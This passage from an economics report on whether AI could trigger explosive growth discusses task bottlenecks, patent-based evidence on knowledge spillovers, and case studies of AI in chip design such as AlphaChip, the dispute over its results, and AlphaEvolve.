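| 100 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.00 |

Here, a hundredfold increase in AI labour less than doubles research effort. Under Cobb-Douglas, the weight would have stayed at 0.50, and the same increase would have made research effort ten times as large.

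AI's weight replaces f in the threshold formula, so the loops weaken as AI labour grows. In the simulation with 20% automation in every sector, the weight starts at 0.20 if AI and people initially contribute equally to each task they do. With an elasticity of 0.5 everywhere, the total starts at 1.51, as before. It falls below 1 once AI labour has grown by about 60% and is only 0.18 after a tenfold increase, so the economy grows faster only temporarily.

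Automation spillovers cannot prevent this as long as automation shares stay fixed. They speed up research by improving AI, but the tasks AI does are no longer what limits research. A software breakthrough that made AI a million times better would bring chip research closer to its ceiling without raising it. Direct spillovers do not depend on AI's weight, but they have apparently never been strong enough to produce explosive growth on their own.

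A sector where AI does every task has no human bottleneck and keeps its weight of 1. In the six-year simulation, this would be true of software research but not of the other sectors. At 5% automation and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI could make research in those sectors more than 11% faster than it would be without AI. Software would still speed up as chips improved and multiplied, but with an r of 1 it would not reach a singularity. If r in software were above 1, software could reach one on its own, provided that AI really did every task, including the experiments.

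Small differences in the elasticity have large effects. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post about the shortage of chips for experiments, Davidson considers a case equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.83. In that case, unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster, which is still a large speedup. He also quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

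The ceiling also helps explain GATE's high growth rates. GATE's standard setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. By the same kind of calculation, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would raise the economy's total labour input about 2.5-fold if people moved to the remaining tasks, or 1.7-fold if they stayed where they were. An economy that made most of this gain within a few years would grow extremely fast, then slow down unless AI took over more tasks.

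### Evidence for bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much AI could speed up a research project with a fixed budget. The answer depends on the share of tasks AI does, how good it is at them and how strongly the tasks depend on each other. For the last factor, Jones uses an earlier study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated this dependence in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Tasks appeared to be complements in every field, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5 in the median field.

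That study is indirect evidence about AI because it examined variation in the people on a team, not improvements in machines. But Benjamin Jones also points to a machine improvement that has already happened. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take him his whole life by hand. Economics has not sped up nearly as much, because economists still have to decide what to study, find the data and interpret the answer.

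In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending and the elasticity is 0.5. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would become 2.25 times as fast. Removing the time those tasks used to take would speed it up by a factor of 1.5, and spending the money saved on people would multiply that by another 1.5, because it would buy 1.5 times as much human research. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, and microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings account for the rest, research would speed up by just 44%.

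Taking over new tasks helps much more, provided that AI is also good at them. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do about half of the tasks that people do now, even if it were infinitely productive. If it did 60% of them, it would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, and if it did 80%, only about ten times. An infinitely productive AI could speed research up at most fourfold by taking over 25% of human tasks, but 225-fold by taking over 90%.

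He expects large differences between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could eventually do nearly all of the work. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments that thinking cannot replace. This supports Davidson and colleagues' choice of software as the sector most likely to reach full automation. It also raises doubts about how far hardware research can be automated, because chipmakers have to test designs and manufacturing processes on real equipment. Their threshold depends heavily on hardware research.

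His calculations describe the initial effect of better AI on a single project. They leave out feedback loops, so they don't show whether a tenfold speed-up would fade as ideas get harder to find or set off further gains in other sectors.

### How fast would automation have to be?

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not rule out explosive growth if AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough. The same number of people can then concentrate on a shrinking share of the tasks, which raises the ceiling on research effort.

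With an elasticity of 0.5, AI keeps its weight in research only if the ratio of human tasks to AI tasks halves every time AI labour quadruples relative to human labour. The table shows what this requires, starting from the same sector as before.

| AI labour relative to human labour | Share of tasks AI must do | Research effort (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 76% | 4.3 |
| 100 | 91% | 30 |
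| 10,000 | 99% | 2,550 |

With automation at this speed, research effort eventually grows as fast as AI labour itself, almost as if AI did everything.

Explosive growth could still occur with much slower automation. If returns to research are 1 in software and 5 in hardware, research effort has to rise by a little more than 1% for every 6% increase in AI labour to keep growth explosive. The ceiling, H/(1 − f)², rises by about 2% when the share of tasks left to people falls by 1%. So in both sectors that share would have to fall by more than about 17% with every tenfold increase in AI labour. This is an illustration based on the formula above, and it depends on the high return for hardware. If that return were 3, the figure would be 25%.

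Even this slower schedule gets harder to keep, because in explosive growth each tenfold increase in AI labour takes less time than the one before. If the first took three years and a later one took three months, AI would have to take over the next 17% of human tasks twelve times as fast. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year isn't fast enough, which is why Aghion and colleagues found only steady growth in that case. Automation in Farboodi and colleagues' simulations slows over time, so it would fall even further behind.

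The last tasks are also likely to be the hardest. They may require physical work, legal approval or judgements that people do not want to leave to a machine. If AI could do 95% of research tasks but never the remaining 5%, research effort would level off at 400 times what people could achieve without AI. The model would then produce an enormous acceleration but no singularity.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explores how automation might continue if the past is a guide. (Charles Jones also introduced the idea equation used throughout the theory.) Jones and Tonetti studied American industries over the past 40 to 70 years and asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each period. They call this a "heroic measurement."

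Their historical results partly support Davidson and colleagues. If machines had been limited to the tasks they did in 1950, but had improved at those tasks as fast as they actually did, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, so most of that growth came from giving rapidly improving machines new tasks.

But automation in their data was fairly slow. Within a given task, machines' productivity rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines do half the tasks, the elasticity is 0.5 and machine labour outgrows human labour by 3% a year, machines have to take over only about 0.7% of the remaining human tasks in the first year to keep their weight constant. If machine labour instead grew tenfold in that year, they would have to take over 52%. Past rates of automation are therefore little evidence that automation could keep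 up with an explosion in AI labour.

Jones and Tonetti put their measurements into a model where machines gradually take over tasks in production and research, and new ideas speed up automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, economic growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

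Both sides' models allow explosive growth, but they differ by decades on when it could happen. Davidson and colleagues' simulations start with a sudden shock and ignore bottlenecks, whereas Jones and Tonetti let automation build up from historical rates, with bottlenecks at every stage. Neither pair of assumptions fits a future in which AI quickly takes over most software research but bottlenecks persist in laboratories and factories.

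Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and the results have changed between versions. In early March 2026, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quoted the paper's prediction that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. The version from the end of that month puts the explosion around 2060. In July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Charles Jones, described a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040.

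In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that the large gains will come late because growth can't speed up much until machines do the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

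## Knowledge flows between fields in patents and history

Davidson and colleagues' simulations leave out direct spillovers, so chipmakers in the model economy learn nothing from optics or chemistry. Economists and historians have tried to measure how much researchers in one field gain from discoveries in another. Most of their evidence comes from a time when AI did little or no research, which makes it easier to interpret. A spillover from chemistry to electronics in 1985, for example, must have been direct, because it can't have passed through AI.

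### Turning citations into a network

Patents cite earlier patents on related inventions. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used these citations to map how 36 fields of technology draw on each other. Their data cover 1.8 million American patents applied for between 1975 and 2004. For each field, they calculated what share of its citations to other fields went to each one. Before 1995, for example, about 25% of the citations from nuclear and X-ray technology to other fields went to electrical measuring and testing. These shares form a matrix with receiving fields as rows and sending fields as columns, as in the matrices used for the explosion test.

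The map of patent citations between fields changes slowly. Its entries for one decade have a correlation above 0.9 with those for the next decade, and above 0.8 with those two decades later. Most citations stay within a field, but Acemoglu and colleagues focus on those that cross between fields. These links are better evidence that knowledge spreads, because a field's past growth may predict its future growth for many reasons, such as rising government funding.

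Citation shares show where a field's outside help comes from, but not how much difference it makes. Suppose patents in optics and chemistry each make 70% of their citations to their own field and 30% to the other. Each row of the matrix of citation shares adds up to 1, and any such matrix has a largest eigenvalue of exactly 1. The eigenvalue would still be 1 if only 1% of citations crossed between the fields. So we can't tell from citation shares alone whether a feedback loop is above or below the explosion threshold.

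Individual citations are also imperfect evidence of learning. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2023) points out that applicants must by law describe earlier inventions, which also limits what the new patent can claim. A citation shows that two inventions are related, but the inventor may never have read the older patent. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2025) adds that citation rates have risen over time and differ widely between fields. Some applicants leave out relevant patents, or cite them only when doing so helps protect their own invention or block a competitor.

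Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues instead compared the wording of 6.5 million patent abstracts, and found larger effects of one sector on another than they did with citations. One possible reason is that citations mainly trace leading technologies, while the text also reveals similarities between small improvements. If so, citation studies miss some of the help researchers get from other fields.

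### Does progress spread along the links?

Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether the citation network predicts innovation. They measured how often patents in one field cited those in another in each of the ten years after the earlier invention. They then combined these pre-1995 citation rates with the number of recent patents in the cited fields to predict how many patents each field would produce from 1995 to 2004.

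Fields with 10% more expected patents had about 8% more actual patents. Part of this relationship could reflect large fields staying large. When Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for each field's usual size and the yearly changes common to all fields, the figure was 8.5%. It fell to 3–4% when they repeated the test on 353 narrower patent classes.

For example, chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology had similar patenting rates from 1975 to 1984. Coatings drew heavily on a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies, while nuclear and X-ray technology drew on electrical measuring and testing. Patenting then grew much faster in the miscellaneous chemical technologies than in electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

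Linked fields might also grow together because of a common cause. A boom in consumer electronics, for example, could lead to more patents on both screens and batteries, even if screen and battery engineers learned nothing from each other. Acemoglu and colleagues checked for this using the direction of citations. If knowledge spreads from cited to citing fields, growth in the fields that a given field cites should predict its later patents better than growth in the fields that cite it, and they found that it did.

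Liu and Ma provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, using more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent offices. They looked at changes in tax rules that made research cheaper in some sectors than in others. The resulting innovations were followed by more innovation in the sectors that cite them, but not in the sectors they cite. A boom shared by these sectors would be unlikely to produce this one-way pattern. They also found that knowledge spread much more strongly along citation links than between suppliers and customers.

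The distinction between citations and trade matters because a supplier can help its customers innovate by selling them better parts, without teaching them anything. Hötte examined both kinds of link for 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. Industries went on to patent more and sell more when the industries they cited heavily produced more patents. Trade with growing suppliers also helped some industries, but the effect varied. The results were strongest after 2000.

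Growing demand from customers did not lead to more innovation in Hötte's data. This is not a direct test of the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, because Hötte compared demand across industries, while the model economy spends a fixed share of its total output on chips.

Each field seems to get most of its help from a few closely related fields. Acemoglu and colleagues found a robust connection between a patent class and the ten classes it drew on most, but the connection weakened beyond those ten. Direct spillovers may therefore be strong between a few pairs of sectors and close to zero between most others. By contrast, a better AI model could simultaneously help every field that uses AI.

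Spillovers also take time to appear. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues studied 128 technology sectors and found that a burst of innovation in neighbouring sectors raised a sector's own innovation within about five years, after which the effect disappeared. Becoming better connected to other sectors took longer to raise innovation, but the effect lasted longer. The theory also predicts that the speed-up from a single gain in another sector will fade.

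It is less clear how far these results apply beyond computing. Acemoglu and colleagues' findings hold when any single field is removed, but not when all computer and communications fields are removed. Their data may mostly show how the spread of digital technology changed American industry. This makes the data useful for studying chips and software, but weak evidence about links between other fields, such as chemistry and farm machinery.

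### Loops among patent classes

Spillovers run from cited fields to citing fields, so two fields that cite each other can help each other. Patents on computer peripherals cite communications patents more than the reverse. If these citations reflect useful knowledge, the two fields form a feedback loop, with the stronger link running from communications to peripherals.

Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, searched for larger loops without using citations. They assigned the patents of about 500,000 companies to more than 3,000 regions in 39 countries and recorded, for each year from 1980 to 2011, which of 121 technology classes each region specialised in. They drew a link from one class to another if regions that specialised in the first were unusually likely to specialise in the second a year later. They judged what was unusual by comparing the real data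 with 1,000 randomly generated versions.

In the early 1980s, almost all the classes in loops were in chemistry and metallurgy. Together with the classes they fed, they accounted for about 10% of patents. By 2010, this combined group included about half of all classes, and in the last decade of the data it accounted for almost 80% of patents. Most classes in the group were themselves in loops. By then, every class in the electricity section, which includes electronics, was in a loop, while textiles and paper stayed almost entirely outside.

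Napolitano and colleagues also calculated the network's largest eigenvalue and found that it rose over the period. But they recorded each link only as present or absent, and their simple growth model has no diminishing returns, so any closed loop in their model leads to exponential growth, however weak the real spillovers are. An eigenvalue above zero in their network shows that a loop exists, but not whether it is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which Davidson and colleagues' test measures.

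The links between patent classes may not all be spillovers. A region that attracts many engineers could build up expertise in electronics one year and in optics the next, even if discoveries in neither field helped the other. Classes in loops had many more patents than classes outside them, about ten times as many in 2011, but popular fields may have entered the network because they were already growing.

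### Theory and practice before industrialisation

In 2002, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that modern economic growth began in the eighteenth century, when theoretical knowledge about how nature works and practical knowledge about how to make things started to improve each other.

Waterwheels, for example, improved through an exchange between mathematics and engineering. Mathematicians such as Leonhard Euler tried to explain how flowing water drives a wheel, and their early theories were usually wrong. But engineers used the unsettled questions to choose specific designs to test with models and careful measurements, and the results improved the theory. Traditional wheels had captured about 30 to 40% of the water's energy, and the new designs captured 60 to 80%.

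In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, Koschnick (2026) tested whether this pattern was common. He used a catalogue of almost 286,000 titles published between 1600 and 1800, and short descriptions of patents from after 1700. Titles at the time were about 55 words long and worked like short abstracts. About 6,300 of the titles were on theoretical subjects such as physics, astronomy and chemistry, and about 4,800 were on practical ones such as navigation, instruments and the trades.

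Books from this period rarely contain usable citations, so Koschnick measured influence by comparing the wording of their titles. A language model trained mainly on historical texts placed titles with similar meanings close together. To see whether a navigation manual from 1765 had drawn on theory, for example, he measured how close its title was to theoretical titles from the previous 20 years. He then did the same for the 20 recent practical titles most similar to the manual's. If the manual was closer to theory than they were, he counted it as having received a spillover. He treated a title as innovative if it resembled the next 20 years of work in its own field more than it resembled earlier work.

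The table compares titles in the same field and year. It shows the percentage by which a title's innovativeness rose with a 1% increase in the spillover it received.

| Period | From theory to practice | From practice to theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1720 | negative | about zero |
| 1720–1739 | changing sign | about zero |
| 1740–1759 | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| 1760–1779 | 0.146 | 0.114 |

The growth models above have no equivalent of these negative values, because in them knowledge from another sector can only help. But a bad theory can mislead engineers. Followers of Aristotle believed that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height. In fact, pumps failed above about 10 metres. Other ideas worked but cost too much, such as melting metal with a burning glass.

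Koschnick checked whether changes in writing style could explain the results. He repeated the test with 44 other kinds of books, from poetry to law. Only medicine had a larger effect than theory or practice, and only in one direction and one period. The main pattern also held after a language model rewrote every title in plain English, even though this replaced more than half the words.

Koschnick's evidence has other weaknesses. The measure of innovativeness has a correlation of only 0.02 with later citations to eighteenth-century patents. When he counted patents as a source of practical knowledge, the effect of practice on theory in the last period was no longer statistically significant. He also found no significant effect of theory on textile patents, even though textiles were a leading industry of the Industrial Revolution.

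He describes the results as associations, and differences between authors may explain part of them. Among practical writers, fellows of the Royal Society, England's leading scientific society, drew about 9% more on theory than others did. Contact with scientists may have helped them. But unusually able people may also have been more likely to join the society, read widely and write original books, which could produce some of the same pattern even if ideas from the other field didn't help.

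If the effects are real, the two kinds of knowledge formed a bilateral loop by the mid-eighteenth century. Koschnick calls the loop positive when both effects are above zero, a much weaker condition than self-sustaining growth. If, for illustration, the values for 1760–1779 were values of φ, the exponent of a direct spillover, their product would be about 0.017. For the loop to be explosive on its own, the product of the two sectors' values of β, which measures diminishing returns, would have to be smaller than that. If the two values were equal, each would have to be below about 0.13.

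### What better chips do for software research

None of these studies isolates the direct link from hardware to software, which is the one that matters most for AI. Software researchers can run their experiments on a faster chip without citing its patents or borrowing its designers' ideas. Similarly, Koschnick's method would not detect that a better telescope had helped an eighteenth-century astronomer if the title of his next book mentioned only planets.

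The best evidence on this link comes from the history of AI training. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they didn't test added less than another tenfold, so the total gain was less than 100-fold.

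Much of the missing gain appeared only in larger training runs. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, have a larger advantage over the older LSTM networks when more computing power is used. Gundlach and colleagues took this into account and could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

Someone who invented the transformer with only small computers would therefore have gained little from it. More computing power made the invention more valuable, even if it did not speed up the discovery. In the model, by contrast, doubling software quality doubles AI labour whether a company has a thousand chips or a million.

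The difference also affects estimates of software's returns to research. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold. If research effort grew equally fast in both cases, r for small models would be less than half what the original estimate implies. Part of the apparently high return to software research would then be a return to larger computers.

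Large-scale gains are also harder to find if small experiments do not reveal them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to compare each company's mix of staff and computing power as the relative costs of the two changed.

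Their answer depends on what counts as an experiment. If only the total amount of research computing power matters, extra researchers can substitute for it fairly easily. But if experiments have to keep up with the size of the largest models, researchers and computing power are complements, and a shortage of computing power limits what extra researchers can do. If a company's computing power grows tenfold but its largest models also need ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. The data, from four companies, are too limited to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

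In either version, computing power is an input to research, like laboratory space or microscopes. A knowledge spillover would instead occur if, for example, a programmer learned how a new chip moves data and wrote an algorithm that moves less of it. Any number of programmers can use that idea at the same time, and they keep it even if they lose access to the chips.

The growth equation can hide this difference. Suppose computing power for experiments makes up two thirds of software research effort and λ is 1. Doubling the speed of every chip then makes software research 59% faster, exactly as a direct spillover with a φ of 0.67 would. But buying twice as many of the old chips would have the same effect without any progress in hardware research. And if computing power and researchers are complements, the effect shrinks as computing power becomes plentiful, so a constant φ would misdescribe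 it. Counting computing power as research effort is therefore safer.

### Can these estimates supply a value for φ?

Estimating φ requires knowing how much faster the same researchers in one field would work if technology in another field became 1% better. Citation shares don't measure this, and Napolitano and colleagues' loops show only whether links exist. Koschnick measures how original individual titles were, not how fast knowledge grew, so his results are better evidence of a spillover's sign than of its size.

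Some studies of spillovers measure research spending instead. *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (Trinh and Montoya-Blandón, 2026) found that American companies spend more on research when the companies they are linked to spend more. About a third of the 1,150 companies in the study responded much more strongly than the rest. But a company may spend more because it fears falling behind a competitor, even if the competitor's discoveries don't make its own researchers more productive.

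The closest substitutes for φ are estimates of how much patenting in one field responds to earlier innovation in others. Liu and Ma's are especially close because they use tax changes to separate spillovers from common causes. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues also use an equation much like the theory's, in which a sector's output of innovations depends partly on how innovative its neighbours are. These estimates may still be too high, because a promising discovery in another field can lead companies to hire more researchers as well as make their existing ones more productive.

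Converting patents into technological progress is a bigger difficulty. Suppose hardware supplies a quarter of the expected patents in software. If the number of hardware patents is 10% higher than usual for ten years, expected software patents rise by 2.5%. Actual software patents rise by about 2.1%, according to Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate for broad fields.

Suppose each hardware patent improves the technology by the same percentage, and hardware quality normally grows by 45% a year (the earlier example's 37% with continuous compounding). Ten years with 10% more patents would then add one extra year of growth, leaving chips about 45% better than otherwise. If that improvement makes software research 2.1% faster, φ is only about 0.06. In a field like materials, with growth of 3% a year, the same extra patents would improve the technology by only 3%, and φ would be about 0.7. Using the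 lower estimate for narrow patent classes reduces these values to about 0.02 and 0.3.

If β is 1 in software, a φ of 0.06 would make the direct link from hardware weaker than any link considered earlier, while a φ of 0.7 from materials would make that link very strong. Yet both values come from the same response in patents. To tell them apart, economists would have to measure the technologies' performance directly, such as calculations per second for chips, but many fields have no comparable measure.

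## Cases of AI speeding research across sectors

A company that uses AI in its own research can report which task the AI did and how much it helped, whereas economists have to infer spillovers from patents. Many of the best-documented cases come from Google, though most of the figures are the company's own. Google develops AI models and also designs the chips that run them, so a gain in either can benefit the other within the company.

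The cases below provide evidence for individual steps in the loop between AI and chips, but none measures a full trip around it.

### AlphaChip

Engineers designing a chip have to decide where to place its large blocks, such as memory arrays. A good layout keeps the wires between blocks short and leaves enough room for them. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reported that an AI system at Google could produce a layout in under six hours, while engineers needed months.

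The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, places one block at a time on a grid. A formula then scores the finished layout by its estimated wire length, density and congestion. Over many attempts, AlphaChip learns which placements score higher, a method known as reinforcement learning. Engineers can also train it on older chips before it starts on a new one.

According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google used AlphaChip's layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. Google's figures, reported by The Decoder, show that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts, and 25 blocks in the later Trillium, with wires 6.2% shorter.

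Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs, so any improvement in the chips also benefited AI. The size of that benefit is unknown. Wires that are 6.2% shorter may save power and time, but they don't make a chip 6.2% faster, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for the effect on the whole chip. Layout is also only one stage of chip design. If it takes two months of a two-year project and everything else has to wait for it, doing it instantly would shorten the project by about 8%.

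The link back from AI to chip research is even weaker. AlphaChip is a specialised system that does not use a language model, so improving Gemini does not improve AlphaChip's layouts. In the theory's terms, the relevance σ of progress in language models to AlphaChip is about zero.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

How much AlphaChip helped also depends on what engineers would have used instead. In 2022, another group at Google claimed that simulated annealing, a much older method, produced better layouts. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, along with some that don't, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent layout it finds.

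In September 2023 *Nature*, which had published the original paper, warned readers that it was investigating the paper's performance claims. A day later it withdrew an accompanying article by Andrew Kahng, a chip design researcher at the University of California, that had praised the results (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023). In 2024 the Google team published an addendum in *Nature* and released a version of AlphaChip already trained on other chips.

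Another critic, Igor Markov, compared the existing studies and argued that AlphaChip did not deliver the advances Google had claimed. Data Center Dynamics notes that Markov worked for Synopsys, a competitor that sells chip design software. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had tested AlphaChip unfairly. They said an independent test led by Kahng's group skipped the practice stage, used too little computing power, possibly stopped some training too early, and relied on outdated chip technology. They also said that with simple scripts AlphaChip beat the annealing results from the 2022 study.

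Kahng's group then repeated its tests with these objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) used Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, doubled the recommended length of training and added designs in a modern 7-nanometre technology. On the one test design that Google has made public, the group's AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's own reference run, which suggests that the group trained it correctly, but annealing still did better than AlphaChip.

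The table shows their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in an older 45-nanometre technology. The timing figure adds up how late signals arrive across the chip, so lower is better.

| Method | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Total delay of late signals (nanoseconds) | Computing used (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 100 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 87 | 3,013 | 896 |
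| Commercial tool from Cadence | 70 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 78 | 322 | under 12 hours of work |

AlphaChip did better in some of the other tests. Across three processors, each in three technologies, it produced better timing than annealing in six of nine cases, while annealing produced shorter wires in seven. On the two larger processors, human experts beat AlphaChip on the original paper's measures in five of six cases. Cadence's tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases.

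The human experts also took surprisingly little time, given that Google compares AlphaChip with weeks or months of human effort. The test processors may be easier to lay out than a TPU, or Google's figure may include many rounds of revision. Either way, the time AlphaChip saves depends a great deal on which human work it is compared with.

The dispute remains open. Cheng and colleagues write that as of November 2025 the original data and code were still not fully available, and that AlphaChip's pre-training and its performance on larger designs, among other questions, need further tests. AlphaChip may do better on Google's TPU blocks, which are secret, because it has been trained on earlier ones. The researcher Patrick Madden told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the dispute by running AlphaChip on the public benchmarks itself.

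AlphaChip strengthens a feedback loop only to the extent that it improves on the best available alternative. If Google's engineers could have got equally good layouts from a commercial tool, AlphaChip's contribution to chip research would be close to zero, even though its layouts are in millions of dollars' worth of working chips. Google's comparison of AlphaChip with its own engineers doesn't show whether a commercial tool would have done as well.

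### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve comes closer to a closed loop because it runs on Gemini and has helped improve both Gemini's training and a TPU circuit. Gemini suggests changes to a program, and an automatic test scores each new version. The system stores the results and gives Gemini some of the earlier programs as starting points for the next round (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). After many rounds, the program may be better than anything engineers had written. The method needs problems whose answers a computer can score, so it suits software and circuits better than laboratory science.

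Google tried AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, with these results.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | the rule already in use |
| Matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini | code 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | a rule designed by experts |
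| Attention code used to run a language model | 32% faster | code that a compiler had already optimised |
| Arithmetic circuit for a TPU | unnecessary bits removed | an already highly optimised circuit |

The first two are engineering savings. Recovering 0.7% of computing resources is like adding seven machines to every thousand, and only some of them will do AI research. Google measured this gain after introducing the rule across all its data centres, not only in simulation. Cutting training time by 1% shortens a three-month run by about a day. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, ordinary progress brings a 1% improvement about every three days.

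Even so, the training result is unusual because Novikov and colleagues measured a gain that returned to AI. Gemini helped write code that made Gemini cheaper to train. Because that code is software, this is an example of software research speeding up its own sector. It would contribute to the upper left entry in the matrix of links, which represents software's effect on itself, and not to a loop between sectors.

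The circuit is the only item in the table that links software to hardware research. AlphaEvolve found a simple way to remove unnecessary bits, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the conventional software that turns circuit descriptions into detailed designs independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Finding the change earlier might still have saved some design time, but Novikov and colleagues give no figure.

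The work on Gemini's training code provides better evidence of faster research. Tuning this code used to take several months of engineering, and AlphaEvolve reduced that to days of automated experiments. If three months became three days, tuning became 30 times as fast. The effect on AI research as a whole depends on how much of the research consists of such work. If the share is 2% and research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, even instant tuning would speed up research by only about 2%.

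The last step of the loop would be for a better Gemini to make AlphaEvolve more productive. Better models probably do help, since Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was worse at finding faster ways to multiply matrices with only a small language model than with its usual mix of small and large models. But this evidence is indirect, because they did not test whether a Gemini model trained with the faster code went on to find more improvements than its predecessor.

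The AlphaEvolve paper describes the gains so far as moderate and says that each improvement takes months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. It also suggests strengthening the loop by training future models on AlphaEvolve's discoveries, so that they could give better answers without repeating the whole search.

### AI in chip design in 2026

By May 2026, Google engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design the next generation of TPUs, according to *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's account of the system's first year. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called one of its circuit designs "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it directly into the new chips. He may have meant the circuit from 2025, in which case this is further progress on an old case rather than a new one. Google DeepMind does not identify the circuit or state how much power,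 area or time it saved.

AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache, a small, fast memory that holds data a computer is likely to need again soon. This took two days, while an earlier effort by engineers took months. As with the training code, the speed-up applies to one task, and Google DeepMind does not report how much sooner a chip or any other product was ready as a result.

Substrate, a semiconductor company, used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to speed up software that simulates how chipmakers print circuit patterns onto silicon. The simulations became several times faster, so the company can now run much larger ones. This is a spillover from software to chip research, and it could benefit AI in turn if the larger simulations lead to better or cheaper chips. So far, Google DeepMind has reported faster simulations but not better or cheaper chips.

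Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence. At its launch, the company announced that AI models would design chips, which would then be used to train better models (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Investors valued it at $4 billion within about two months. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted at the time that the company had no commercial chip and that its case rested largely on the founders' earlier work, not on public benchmarks. Investors' confidence therefore depends partly on AlphaChip, whose benefits other researchers still dispute.

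Goldie and Mirhoseini gave more details in October 2026, as reported in Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Conventional methods divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each one separately, while Ricursive's system optimises the whole chip at once. The founders said this produces complex, wavy layouts, but they left further details for later. The idea could work, since the best position for one block often depends on all the others, but the hoped-for benefit to AI has not yet appeared.

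Using AI to design chips faster might also lead companies to develop more kinds of chips. Goldie said that companies have to be very selective when a chip takes six months to two years to design. If it took a week, they could develop special chips for spacecraft, virtual reality or biological computing. Only some of these additional chips would make AI itself more productive.

### Materials and electricity

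AlphaEvolve has also sped up work in fields whose discoveries do not improve AI directly. Schrödinger, which develops software for chemistry and materials research, used it to make machine-learned force fields about four times as fast to train and to run. These AI models predict the forces between atoms, and researchers use them to test possible molecules and materials on a computer before making any in a laboratory.

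Gabriel Marques, who leads machine learning at Schrödinger, said that companies can now screen candidates in days instead of months. The effect on a whole research project is likely to be smaller. If simulations make up 20% of the work, running them four times as fast would speed up research by 32% under the Cobb-Douglas formula. If research instead needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the speedup would be only 18%, because the laboratory work takes as long as before.

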